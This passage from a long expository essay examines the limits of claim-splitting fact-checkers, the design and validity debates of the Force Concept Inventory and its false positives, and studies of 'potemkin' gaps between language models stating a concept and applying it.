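But the score depends on which facts are on the list. If the retrieved documents describe the test without mentioning how rare the disease is, leaving that out doesn't lower the reply's score. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the retrieved documents distort the score.

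The reply could also earn full marks without improving its advice. Jafari and colleagues tell the judge to count a fact as covered if the reply's statements together guarantee that it is true. Once the reply states that the disease affects 1% of people, its three percentages guarantee that about 9% of people with a positive result are ill. A judge could therefore mark all five facts as covered. But readers don't automatically work out everything a set of facts implies. Gigerenzer's gynaecologists had all three percentages, and most still got the answer wrong.

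Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies and two sets of general questions. Their conclusion that models do much better on precision than on recall holds for the biographies and for one set of questions, LongForm, where precision was between 20% and 33% and recall between 4% and 9%. On the other set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Precision was surprisingly low, at 6% to 14% for biographies. The largest group of claims was those that the retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted, so the low figures may reflect limited evidence as much as bad answers. The models were better at including the few most important facts than at covering the whole list, which is mildly reassuring, although one missing fact was enough to spoil the screening example.

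Researchers who study fake news look for omissions by comparing an article with related material. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that writes out the missing fact in words so that later steps can use its content. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to classify the omissions found by a similar system. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and the views of people with a stake in the story, while real news more often left out complexity. Because honest reporting also leaves things out, a detector must distinguish the omissions that matter from those that don't.

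A list of facts does little to reveal changes in emphasis. In the experiment by Giannouris and colleagues, the summaries with an institutional goal kept nearly all the facts but reordered and reworded them, so recall would barely have changed. A single word can also mislead. Suppose an official knows that tariffs for France will rise by 10% but says only that this is "possible". The statement follows from what the official knows, so a checker would pass it. But as Chan and colleagues point out, people who hear it will conclude that the rise might not happen.

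### Could a better splitter find the unstated claim?

One objection is that each of these texts contains a false claim that is implied rather than stated. The screening example implies that the person is probably ill, and the reordered story implies that Amy's outing provoked Mike. If conceptual errors are just unstated factual errors, an ordinary checker could catch them if the splitter wrote them out.

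The objection is right when a text states the link between two facts. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Both facts are true, but a planet's mass doesn't directly determine its rotation. An ordinary splitter keeps the two facts and drops the "because". The paper reports that in 50 samples with logical links from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, SAFE lost the link in 60%, VeriScore in 78%, and a third tool, Factcheck-GPT, in 48%.

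Their method checks the link separately. A language model decides whether each sentence contains a causal, conditional, temporal or concessive link (such as "although"). The system then searches for evidence about the link, and five language models vote on whether it holds. If facts and links count equally, the Mars sentence gets 1 for its facts, 0 for its link, and 0.5 overall. Xie and colleagues also had graduate students label 5,706 linked statements in 1,080 machine-written answers. Two annotators agreed on 92% of them, so people can judge stated links about as consistently as they judge single facts. More than three-quarters of the linked statements are false, but only because Xie and colleagues told the model to write false ones.

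Other tools preserve links in different ways. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) gives rules for comparing a causal relation in a claim with one in the evidence. One event may cause, enable, intend or prevent another. Evidence supports the claim if it has the same relation between similar events, and counts against it if the relation is the opposite. Two preventions in a row count as a cause, as when a dam prevents a flood that would have prevented a harvest.

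*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) introduces a method that attaches context to a simple core fact. In the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments," the core fact is that France has a population of 64.5 million, and the date and the exclusion are qualifiers. The method scores each of the three parts separately, so a wrong date loses a third of the marks instead of all of them. A qualifier can also record a cause or a sequence. In ChatGPT's biographies, 44% of the extracted facts needed at least one qualifier, which suggests how much context is lost when only the core facts are kept.

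Liu and colleagues tried five models, and with all of them TriQua's scores were closer to human scores than those of VeriScore or RefChecker, a tool that uses only core facts. But when they checked short claims with the evidence supplied, splitting the claims with TriQua lowered the F1 of their largest Qwen3.5 model from 86.2% to 85.9%, and that of a smaller Qwen3.5 model from 87.6% to 83.5%. Part of the reason is that TriQua rejects a whole claim if any part of it fails. Liu and colleagues also looked at 50 of the smaller model's errors and traced many of them to faulty or ambiguous labels in the test, so the true gap may be narrower.

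These tools deal with links that appear in the text. Xie and colleagues' method looks for a link within one sentence at a time, and they designed their answers to make the links explicit. In the screening example, no sentence contains the faulty link, so the checker would have to look for links between sentences. FActScore's splitter produces about 33 claims per biography. If we round down to 30, each biography has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of claims, and checking every pair in Min and colleagues' 6,500 biographies would take about 2.8 million checks, compared with 195,000 for single claims. Checking pairs is not always enough, because the chance that the person is ill depends on three numbers at once: how rare the disease is, how often the test detects it, and how often it gives a false alarm. To catch an error like this, the checker would have to look at claims in groups of three, and 30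 claims form 4,060 such groups.

Cost alone does not defeat the objection, since models are cheap and getting cheaper, and a model could read the whole text and suggest a few links worth checking. Deciding what the text implies is harder. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) makes a start by instructing its splitter to restore causal, temporal and comparative relations that a sentence leaves out, and to add what the sentence presupposes. Advice to begin treatment presupposes that there is something to treat, so such a splitter might recover the claim that the person is ill.

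Chan and colleagues propose a more direct method, which they call claim expansion. A language model lists the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a statement, including ones that don't strictly follow. The checker then tests each conclusion, and the statement's score is the share it can verify. They suggest this method for future work and do not test it. They warn that a model may invent conclusions that no reader would draw, or produce conclusions that reflect social prejudice.

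The score would also depend on how many conclusions the model listed. If it drew ten from the screening example and nine were harmless, the reply would score 90% even though the tenth was "you are probably ill". Failing any text with one unsupported conclusion would be too strict, because people reasonably draw conclusions that don't follow logically. For example, someone who hears that a central bank may raise interest rates can fairly conclude that it may not raise them.

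*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, gave models a claim and its context without the fuller evidence behind them. The models could often work out how readers would interpret a message. They were considerably less reliable at identifying how the message misled readers, particularly when it did so through missing information. The first result is encouraging for claim expansion, but the second matters more for texts like the screening example, where the fault is a missing number.

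Kekatos and colleagues surveyed 121 works and found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. They add that a split could meet such a criterion and still lose what the text implied.

Even with a complete list of implied claims, the hardest part of the checker's work would remain. The checker can't look up whether this particular person is probably ill, and has to work it out by combining the three percentages correctly, which is the step that most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists got wrong. A checker with the same misconception would mark "you are probably ill" as supported, and the bad reply would look better than before. The objection is correct that many conceptual errors amount to a false claim that nobody wrote down. But finding and judging that claim takes the same understanding that was missing from the reply, and a better splitter doesn't supply it.

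Some conceptual errors don't produce a false claim. The pupil who reads decimals as whole numbers correctly says that 3.671 is larger than 3.4, and this answer implies nothing false about the two numbers. The mistake is in the pupil's rule, which leads to a false claim only when somebody asks about a pair like 3.15 and 3.4.

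## How do science teachers find a misconception behind a right answer?

Since the 1980s, physics teachers have collected questions that expose faulty rules like this pupil's. The best-known collection is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), a multiple-choice test of the ideas behind Newton's laws of motion. In a concept inventory, the wrong options, called distractors, come from common student misconceptions.

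### Building the Force Concept Inventory

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) takes about half of its 29 questions from an earlier test, the Mechanics Diagnostic. According to PhysPort's *Force Concept Inventory*, a guide for physics teachers, the Mechanics Diagnostic's writers based their questions on students' answers to open-ended questions. They then had experts review the questions, refined them through interviews, and gave the test to more than 1,000 students.

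Hestenes and colleagues organised the new test around two lists. One divides the Newtonian concept of force into six parts: the description of motion, each of Newton's three laws, the way forces combine, and the kinds of force. The other lists 28 commonsense beliefs and the wrong options that suggest each one. For example, many students believe that a moving object carries a supply of force, or "impetus", which keeps it going and gradually runs out. When asked about a ball thrown straight up, they say an upward force still acts on it after it leaves the hand and fades as it rises. In Newtonian physics, gravity is the only force on the ball after it leaves the hand, if we ignore the air.

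The second question in the test describes a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car. By Newton's third law, two objects always exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so the right answer is E.

| Option | Belief that it suggests |
|---|---|
| A. The truck exerts more force on the car than the car exerts on the truck | Greater mass means greater force |
| B. The car exerts more force on the truck than the truck exerts on the car | None in the catalogue |
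| C. Neither exerts a force, and the car gets smashed because it is in the way | Obstacles do not exert forces |
| D. The truck exerts a force on the car, but the car exerts none on the truck | Greater mass means greater force |
| E. Each exerts the same force on the other | Newton's third law |

Hestenes and colleagues trace the belief behind A and D to students' metaphor of a collision as a struggle that the stronger side wins. The car does fare worse, but that is because it has less mass, so the same force changes its motion more.

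In regular physics classes at Arizona high schools, 73% of students chose A before the course and 66% still chose it afterwards. The share with the right answer rose only from 21% to 33%. At Harvard, 26% chose A after a mechanics course.

### What students understood after an ordinary course

Teachers usually give the test before and after a course, and report how much of the possible improvement a class achieved:

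normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

These are some of the results that Hestenes and colleagues collected, with the gains worked out from their averages:

| Class | Before | After | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona high schools, regular physics (612 students) | 27% | 48% | 0.29 |
| Arizona State University, regular physics (139) | 52% | 63% | 0.23 |
| Arizona State University, Alan Van Heuvelen's preparatory course (116) | 34% | 63% | 0.44 |
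| Malcolm Wells's high-school honours class (30) | 42% | 78% | 0.62 |

Hestenes and colleagues put the threshold for effective problem solving at about 60%, and the regular high-school classes finished well below it. The lecturer seemed to make little difference. At Arizona State, seven professors taught the regular course to more than a thousand students, and their classes' average end-of-course scores on this test or its predecessor were nearly identical.

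Wells and Van Heuvelen taught differently. Wells gave no lectures and built his lessons around laboratory work and class discussion. His class was small, and he had helped write the test, though he reportedly took care not to teach to it. Later results from 450 college classes with 31,000 students also show higher average gains for more interactive teaching (0.39) than for traditional lectures (0.22), according to PhysPort.

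Eric Mazur, a Harvard physicist, thought his own students would be an exception. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (2007), he recalls that they did well on problems he considered difficult and gave his course good reviews. When he gave them an early version of the test in 1990, one student asked whether to answer the way he had taught them or the way they actually thought about these things.

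Mazur then put pairs of problems on the same topic into his exams. In one pair, on electric circuits, the conceptual problem was to say what happens when someone closes a switch, which took only a basic knowledge of circuits. The standard problem gave numbers and required students to set up and solve two equations. Of the students, 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual problem, though most physicists would call it easier, and only 9% did substantially worse on the standard one. The other 52% had two scores within three points of each other. Some students got zero on the conceptual problem and 10 out of 10 on the standard one.

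More than 40% of the class thought that closing the switch would leave the current through the battery unchanged, and that it would split in two and rejoin. Many of them still solved the equations correctly, so a marker who checked each line of the standard solution would have found nothing wrong. Mazur concluded that these students had memorised a procedure without understanding the physics. This was one class at a very selective university, but he found the same trend in many other pairs of problems that term.

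### Right answers for wrong reasons

A distractor reveals a misconception only if the student chooses it. A student can hold a misconception and still choose the right answer, which is called a false positive.

Two of the inventory's questions show how this happens. In both, a small car is pushing a broken-down truck, but in one the car is speeding up and in the other it has reached a steady speed. The correct answer to both, by Newton's third law, is that the car and the truck push on each other equally. After their course, 64% of the regular Arizona students chose this answer for the steady speed, but only 19% chose it for speeding up. So at least 45% of the students got the steady-speed question right and the other one wrong.

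Many students reason that the two forces must balance because the speed is constant. The forces that balance at a steady speed are the car's forward push on the truck and the resistance holding the truck back. The third law concerns the forces that the car and the truck exert on each other, which are equal at any speed. The speeding-up question is a transfer question, one that applies a concept to a new case where a correct and a mistaken understanding give different answers.

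The most direct way to find a false positive is to interview students about their reasoning. In a clinical interview, the student thinks aloud while answering, and the interviewer asks follow-up questions until the reasoning is clear. Swackhamer interviewed 20 of Wells's students and found that right answers for non-Newtonian reasons were "fairly common". Students who understood a concept rarely chose a wrong answer about it. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat a score below about 80% as an upper limit on a student's understanding.

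Hestenes interviewed 16 first-year graduate students in physics, most of them for more than half an hour. He asked the three who had missed the question about speeding up to draw the forces on each vehicle. None could do it correctly, though all three could find and fix their mistakes when he questioned them step by step. Only two of the 16 really understood why things float. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that the upward force comes from differences in pressure.

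Interviews can uncover reasons nobody expected, but the interviewer has to interpret them. In *A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory*, Hull, Yasuda and Mae (2024) discuss a question about a rocket in space that moves in a straight line after its engine stops. One student chose the right path but thought a forward force was still acting, which is clearly a false positive. Another spoke of adding the rocket's sideways motion to the upward force of the engine. This may have been a loose way of describing two velocities, but Hull and colleagues had decided to judge only what students said, so they counted it as a false positive too.

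**Two-tier tests.** A two-tier test follows each question with a second multiple-choice question about the reason, so a teacher can check a whole class's reasoning without marking written explanations. After the steady-speed question, for instance, it might offer "the speed is constant, so the forces cancel" and "two objects always push on each other equally". However, a student may recognise the textbook reason without being able to use it.

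Test writers also have to know the likely reasons in advance. In *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, Rebello and Zollman (2004) compared four of the inventory's questions with open-ended versions. About the same share of students answered correctly in both formats, but a significant share of the open-ended replies matched none of the inventory's options. A fixed list of reasons could have similar gaps.

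**Sub-questions.** Another approach is to test each idea that the right answer depends on. Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, did this with a question about a ball that someone is swinging in a circle on a string. The string breaks, and the student chooses the ball's path as seen from above. The ball goes off in a straight line because no horizontal force acts on it any more, but some students choose the straight line because they think a force is pushing the ball that way. The sub-questions ask for the direction of the force just after the break, if there is one, and the direction of the ball's velocity. A right answer counts as understanding only if the student gets both sub-questions right as well:

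share of right answers = share with understanding + share of false positives

Suppose 60 students in a hypothetical class of 100 choose the straight path, which is correct, and 40 of them also get both sub-questions right. The other 20 are false positives, a third of the students who chose the correct path.

### How common are false positives?

Yasuda and colleagues wrote sub-questions for four of the 30 questions in the current version of the test and gave them to 1,145 university students in Japan. Earlier interviews with only ten students had found a specific wrong reason for the right answer to three of the four questions, including the one about the truck at a steady speed. In those interviews, eight in ten right answers to the truck question were based on the mistake about balanced forces. Among students with middling scores in the larger study, false positives were much more common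 on these three questions than on the fourth.

Together, the false positives on the four questions made up about 10% of a middling student's total score, or 1.5 marks for a student with 15 out of 30. In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, Hull, Yasuda and colleagues used data from 500 students to estimate the effect of the other 26 questions, and concluded that the true score can be less than half the raw score. This finding is much weaker because it assumes that the results for one question can be extended to 26 others. The marking rule is also strict, since a student who understands the physics but slips on one sub-question counts as a false positive.

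In *Making Sense of Students’ Answers to Multiple-Choice Questions*, Dufresne, Leonard and Gerace (2002) found a higher rate on the inventory's first question. Two metal balls of the same size, one twice as heavy as the other, fall from the same height. Of 527 students, 69% correctly said the balls would land at about the same time. Another 519 students were asked to compare the forces on the balls. Gravity pulls the heavier ball with twice the force, but that ball also needs twice the force to accelerate at the same rate, so the two fall together. Only 35% said the force was about twice as large, and 49% said it was about equal.

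Every student later answered a question about both the time and the force. Dufresne and colleagues pooled the answers from the two groups and estimated that about 60% of the right answers to the original question were false positives. The rate was lower among the 362 students who had answered the original question correctly, of whom 193 (53%) got the combined question wrong.

Dufresne and colleagues suspect that students learned in school that things are "the same" for falling objects, and extended the rule from time to force. If so, science lessons helped create the mistake. Common sense suggests that a greater force acts on a heavier object, which is correct here, so a catalogue of commonsense beliefs would not include the error. Asking students how sure they were would not have revealed it either, because 80% of those who said the forces were equal were confident.

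These rates depend on what counts as understanding. A student who knows as a fact that the balls land together answers correctly, and that answer is a false positive only if the question is meant to test the concept of force. No single rate applies to the whole inventory or to other tests. Smith and Wittmann (2007), in *Applying a resources framework to analysis*, also found false positives on another mechanics test, the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, especially in questions about Newton's third law.

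### Rival theories, wrong categories or fragments?

Researchers disagree about what causes these mistakes. Some think novices have a coherent view of the physical world, something like a rival theory. Badagnani, Petrucci and Cappannini (2017), in *Evidence on the coherence–pieces debate from the force concept inventory*, name Stella Vosniadou as a defender of this view and Andrea diSessa, who co-wrote *Misconceptions Reconceived*, as a defender of the opposite view. DiSessa thinks novices have many small intuitions, such as "more effort brings more result", and that the details of a question determine which ones come to mind. Michelene Chi attributes the error to how students classify a concept. Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, give the example of a student treating force as a substance that can be used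 up.

The theories predict different patterns of answers. If a student has a rival theory in which motion needs a force, the same mistake should appear in questions about a hockey puck, a coin or a rocket. Chi's account also predicts linked errors, but the links should depend on the category in which the student places force. A student who thinks of force as a substance should expect it to run out in both a sliding puck and a tossed coin. If diSessa is right, the student may make the mistake with the coin but not with the puck, even though a physicist would treat them as the same problem.

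The two questions about the car pushing the truck are too few to show whether students reason from fragments or from one consistent wrong rule. Of the regular Arizona students, 69% thought that the car pushed harder than the truck while speeding up, but only 27% thought so at a steady speed. This difference seems to favour fragments, but a student could also answer this way by consistently applying the wrong rule that the car must push harder whenever the speed is rising.

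### What does the score measure?

In 1995 Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller analyzed students' answers using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of questions that people tend to get right or wrong together. If students' knowledge of force had the six parts on the test authors' list, the questions should have fallen into six groups. According to Wells and colleagues, Huffman and Heller found two groups among 145 high-school students and only one among 750 university students. They concluded that the questions were only loosely related and that teachers should be cautious about assuming that the test measured understanding of a "force concept". One explanation they offered was that students' knowledge is fragmented.

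Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, replied that the six parts describe Newton's concept, and that nobody had claimed they describe what is in a student's head. The score measures how far a student is from the Newtonian view, and most of the students in Huffman and Heller's data had not reached it, so their answers would not form Newtonian groups. Hestenes and Halloun accepted that one right answer is weak evidence of understanding. But a false positive becomes less likely as a student answers more related questions correctly, and they were willing to call anyone who scored above 85% a Newtonian thinker.

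Heller and Huffman (1995), in *Interpreting the force concept inventory*, still held, as their opponents quote them, that even high scores do not show that students have a coherent concept of force. For 103 university students who had scored above 85%, they could calculate 300 correlations between pairs of questions, and only 22 were higher than 0.19.

Halloun and Hestenes, in *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, showed why this statistic is misleading for people who get nearly everything right. For two questions, let a be the number of students who miss both, d the number who get both right, and b and c the numbers who miss only one or only the other. The correlation is

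r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Suppose 499 of 500 students get both questions right and one student misses both. Then the correlation, r, is 1. If 498 get both right and the other two each miss a different question, r drops to −0.002, even though the class's results have hardly changed. If everyone gets both right, r is undefined.

This answers Heller and Huffman's evidence well, but it also undermines Hestenes and Halloun's earlier claim. They had guaranteed that if physics professors took the test, every question would correlate almost perfectly with every other. Their later argument implies that a group of near-perfect scorers would more likely produce correlations that are undefined or close to zero.

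Wells and colleagues review later factor analyses, which found five to nine groups of questions, with one group usually accounting for most of the variation. This fits a total score better than six separate scores, but it doesn't show what the total means. Sub-questions test that more directly. Yasuda and colleagues note that high-scoring students are less likely to give false positives, which supports the authors' reading of high scores. The false positives among middling scores support Huffman and Heller's caution. Both sides accepted the inventory as a way to compare courses, and Halloun and Hestenes agreed that judging an individual student requires other information as well.

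### How consistent are students' mistakes?

Correlations between right answers reveal little about misconceptions, so later researchers studied the wrong answers. Badagnani and colleagues gave 26 of the questions to 352 first-year science students in Argentina before they had taken any university physics. They scored 24.8% on average, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. But some wrong options were far more popular than others, so the students were not guessing.

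For each misconception in the catalogue, Badagnani and colleagues then counted how many of each student's answers fitted it. The counts looked much like those from 1,000 tests that a computer had filled in at random. If students had used a belief consistently, some would have chosen it nearly every time and others hardly ever. The comparison is weak for beliefs that appear in only one or two questions, but none of the beliefs showed much consistency.

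Students sound more coherent in interviews. Badagnani and colleagues hypothesize that people predict what will happen by quick intuition and put together a theory only when they have to explain the prediction. If so, the reason a student gives in an interview or two-tier test may not be what produced the answer.

Wells and colleagues found more order among wrong answers in a larger sample, with 4,509 tests from before a course and 4,716 from after. They linked wrong answers that the same students tended to choose, and found nine groups before the course and 11 after it. Most groups matched a known misconception, but others arose because several questions described the same situation. Wells and colleagues say their method cannot show which of the theories is correct.

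*Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (2020) reports a similar analysis that gives more support to the fragments view. It examined the belief that anything moving must have a force pushing it along. Wrong answers that fitted this belief fell into four separate groups, including one about a sled and another about a tossed coin. The groups depended more on the physical law that a question tested than on the misconception.

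These studies suggest that students often repeat a mistake in similar questions but do not reliably make it in different ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that students apply a single theory everywhere, though they could still hold smaller coherent ideas. One transfer question is also not enough to rule out a misconception, because a student may answer correctly about a sled and still make the mistake about a coin.

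Misconceptions also vary between groups of students. Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, repeated three older experiments on impetus, with slight changes, at six American universities. In one, students drew the forces on a swinging pendulum. In the original study, 63% drew a horizontal force that nothing was there to exert. In the new samples, 14.5% did overall, with a range of 4.5% to 36.8% between courses, even when Robertson and colleagues counted such forces in either direction. All the courses used teaching methods that drew on physics education research, which may explain the difference, but the older results may also have been less typical than teachers assumed. Hestenes and colleagues told teachers in 1992 that they need not repeat the interviews with every class because the misconceptions are universal, but the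 newer results are a reason to keep interviewing.

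## Do tests of student understanding work on AI models?

The wrong options in a concept inventory come from students, so they catch the mistakes that students make. If an AI model misunderstood force in a way that no student has, the test might have no option to catch it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument formally, concluding that passing a human exam is good evidence of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

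### Why a few questions are enough for people

No exam can cover the endless cases a concept applies to. Exams still work on people, according to Mancoridis and colleagues, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each way produces a regular pattern of mistakes. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the misunderstanding.

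The argument uses these definitions:

- X is the set of all pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as definitions and examples of it.
- An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1}. It gives 1 to the texts that someone treats as valid and 0 to the rest.
- f* is the correct interpretation.
- F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have.

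A keystone set S is a smallest possible set of texts for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In words, a person who gets every keystone question right must have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every keystone question right but f ≠ f*. Each text it gets wrong is a "potemkin". The name comes from the fake villages the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

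Keystones are therefore a valid test of models if F_l = F_h. (It would be enough for every interpretation that a model can have to be one that people can have too.)

Suppose, as an invented example, that every pupil either compares decimals correctly or reads them as whole numbers. Asking whether 3.15 or 3.4 is larger is then a keystone by itself. A model that compares only the first digit after the decimal point would answer correctly, because 4 is more than 1, but it couldn't tell whether 3.41 or 3.48 is larger. Teachers would have no reason to ask about that second pair, since no pupil in this example compares only the first digit.

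### From definitions to use

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by taking a correct definition as the keystone and then testing whether models could use the concept. They tested seven models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave 224 definitions, of which 94.2% were correct.

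Each model then classified examples as valid or invalid, generated new examples under constraints such as a theme or a required word, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate is based on the share of these answers that were wrong, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
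| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is on a different scale from the other two. Classifying is a yes-or-no task, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues reported twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would give a rate of 1. Classifying therefore looks like the models' worst task, although they made fewer mistakes on it than on the others.

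In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it ended the third line with "soft", though the first line ended with "out". It then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

A single correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, so Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions.

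### Do models agree with themselves?

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent wrong idea of it or no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, write five valid and five invalid examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, each model then judged whether its own example was valid. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model contradicted itself, so 0 means no contradictions and 1 is the score expected from random guessing. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, with an average of 0.22.

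A second automated procedure starts from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model gets a question right, it writes five more questions on the same concept, answers them, and writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. Then it grades both versions without being told which is which. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer when grading it.

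The average rate of disagreement was 0.62, again doubled, so the actual rate was about 31%. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. A model that rejects an answer meant to be right has made a mistake in either answering or grading, and the procedure misses the error when a model accepts a wrong answer. But the bound covers mistakes of any kind, and some could be slips or caused by badly worded questions rather than misunderstandings.

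The two automated measures also rank the same models very differently. o3-mini was almost perfectly coherent about its own examples but had a potemkin rate of 0.66 on the exam questions. Claude 3.5 was one of the least coherent models, at 0.61, but had the lowest potemkin rate, at 0.36. If both measured how well a model understands concepts, their rankings should be more similar.

### How strong is the evidence for potemkins?

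Showing that models fail in non-human ways requires comparing them with people, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. Their selected examples show errors that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, but some of the tasks look hard for anyone. One game-theory task is to write a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone could define this correctly and still get the table wrong. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while no model failed more than 27% of those on psychological biases.

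Some of the answer keys are debatable too. For the biases, psychologists read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting, and decided by majority vote whether each post showed a given bias. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 41% of these classifications but only 9% of those in game theory, where the answers are more definite. Part of the difference may come from reasonable disagreement with the psychologists.

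A correct definition is a poor keystone for people too, because people can know a definition without being able to use it. Some of the physics graduate students Hestenes interviewed could state Archimedes' principle without knowing where the upward force comes from. The theory also assumes that each person has a single interpretation of a concept, but many students answer correctly about a sled and wrongly about a coin. The rhyme example is harder to dismiss as a failing people share, because most people who knew the rule and could hear that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme would have changed the line.

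Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept the example but dispute what it shows. A language model contains many mechanisms working in parallel, and the ones that explain a task may be separate from the ones that perform it. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for instance, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one. Both the sum and the described method are correct, but the model didn't use that method.

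On this view, GPT-4o may have written a bad rhyme because it lacks a sound mechanism for writing rhymes, or because it has one that did not activate, worked from faulty input, or was overridden by other mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann cite research on models that failed to balance parentheses, where strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. They conclude that GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme may be uneven rather than an illusion. The distinction matters for repairing the model, but on either view, a correct explanation of rhyme is weak evidence that the model's next poem will rhyme.

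### Do newer models have the same gap?

All the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested date from 2024 or early 2025. The closest later test is by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, who replaced familiar concepts with puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The usual test is to apply the rule to one new grid. Beger and colleagues added five other tasks:

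- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs follow it
- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one

Five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) were tested on 400 puzzles. They solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58%. Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time.

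Beger and colleagues tried to separate this effect from a real gap between knowing a rule and using it by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least one task in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tasks again, and in 20.2% when given a single kind of task five times. Without the task of making up a new pair, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures could therefore be ordinary unreliability, which repeating one task would also reveal.

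Beger and colleagues also compared each model's program with its other answers. When the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time, so most of the mistakes did not come from consistently applying a wrong rule. The 21% covers only the wrong answers, which were sometimes rare. After writing a correct program, GPT-5.4 misjudged 90 of 3,185 pairs (about 3%). It did worse at making up a new pair, failing 113 of 639 times (18%). MiniMax M2.5 misjudged about 17% of pairs.

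The gap remains, but for the stronger models it is much smaller on some tasks than the 2025 figures suggest. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since one used poems and biases and the other used grids. Most models in the newer experiment also ran at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much they work through a problem before answering. In an extra run without reasoning, Claude passed all five tasks on 22% of the puzzles, compared with 38% with it.

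Research on how models reason about other people's minds has found a similar gap, but its size varies widely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one benchmark a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required it to apply this knowledge. On a second benchmark, the gap was never more than 8.5 points for any model. On a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied questions than on the recognition questions.

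### A physics test that the models had not seen

The first studies of AI models on concept inventories used tests that had been in print for years. In 2023, Wheeler and Scherr found that ChatGPT's wrong answers often mirrored students' misconceptions. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o outscored the average undergraduate who had taken a relevant course, in every area of physics except laboratory skills. It did worse on questions with pictures. Kortemeyer and colleagues could not rule out that some of the tests were in its training data.

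Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided this problem by using an unpublished test. It has 21 questions, many with hand-drawn pictures, about how motion looks from different points of view, such as a riverbank and a moving boat. The physics is standard, but the questions and wrong answer choices were new. In December 2025 and January 2026, Tufino and colleagues asked each of three models every question 30 times, for a total of 1,890 answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 97% right, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students.

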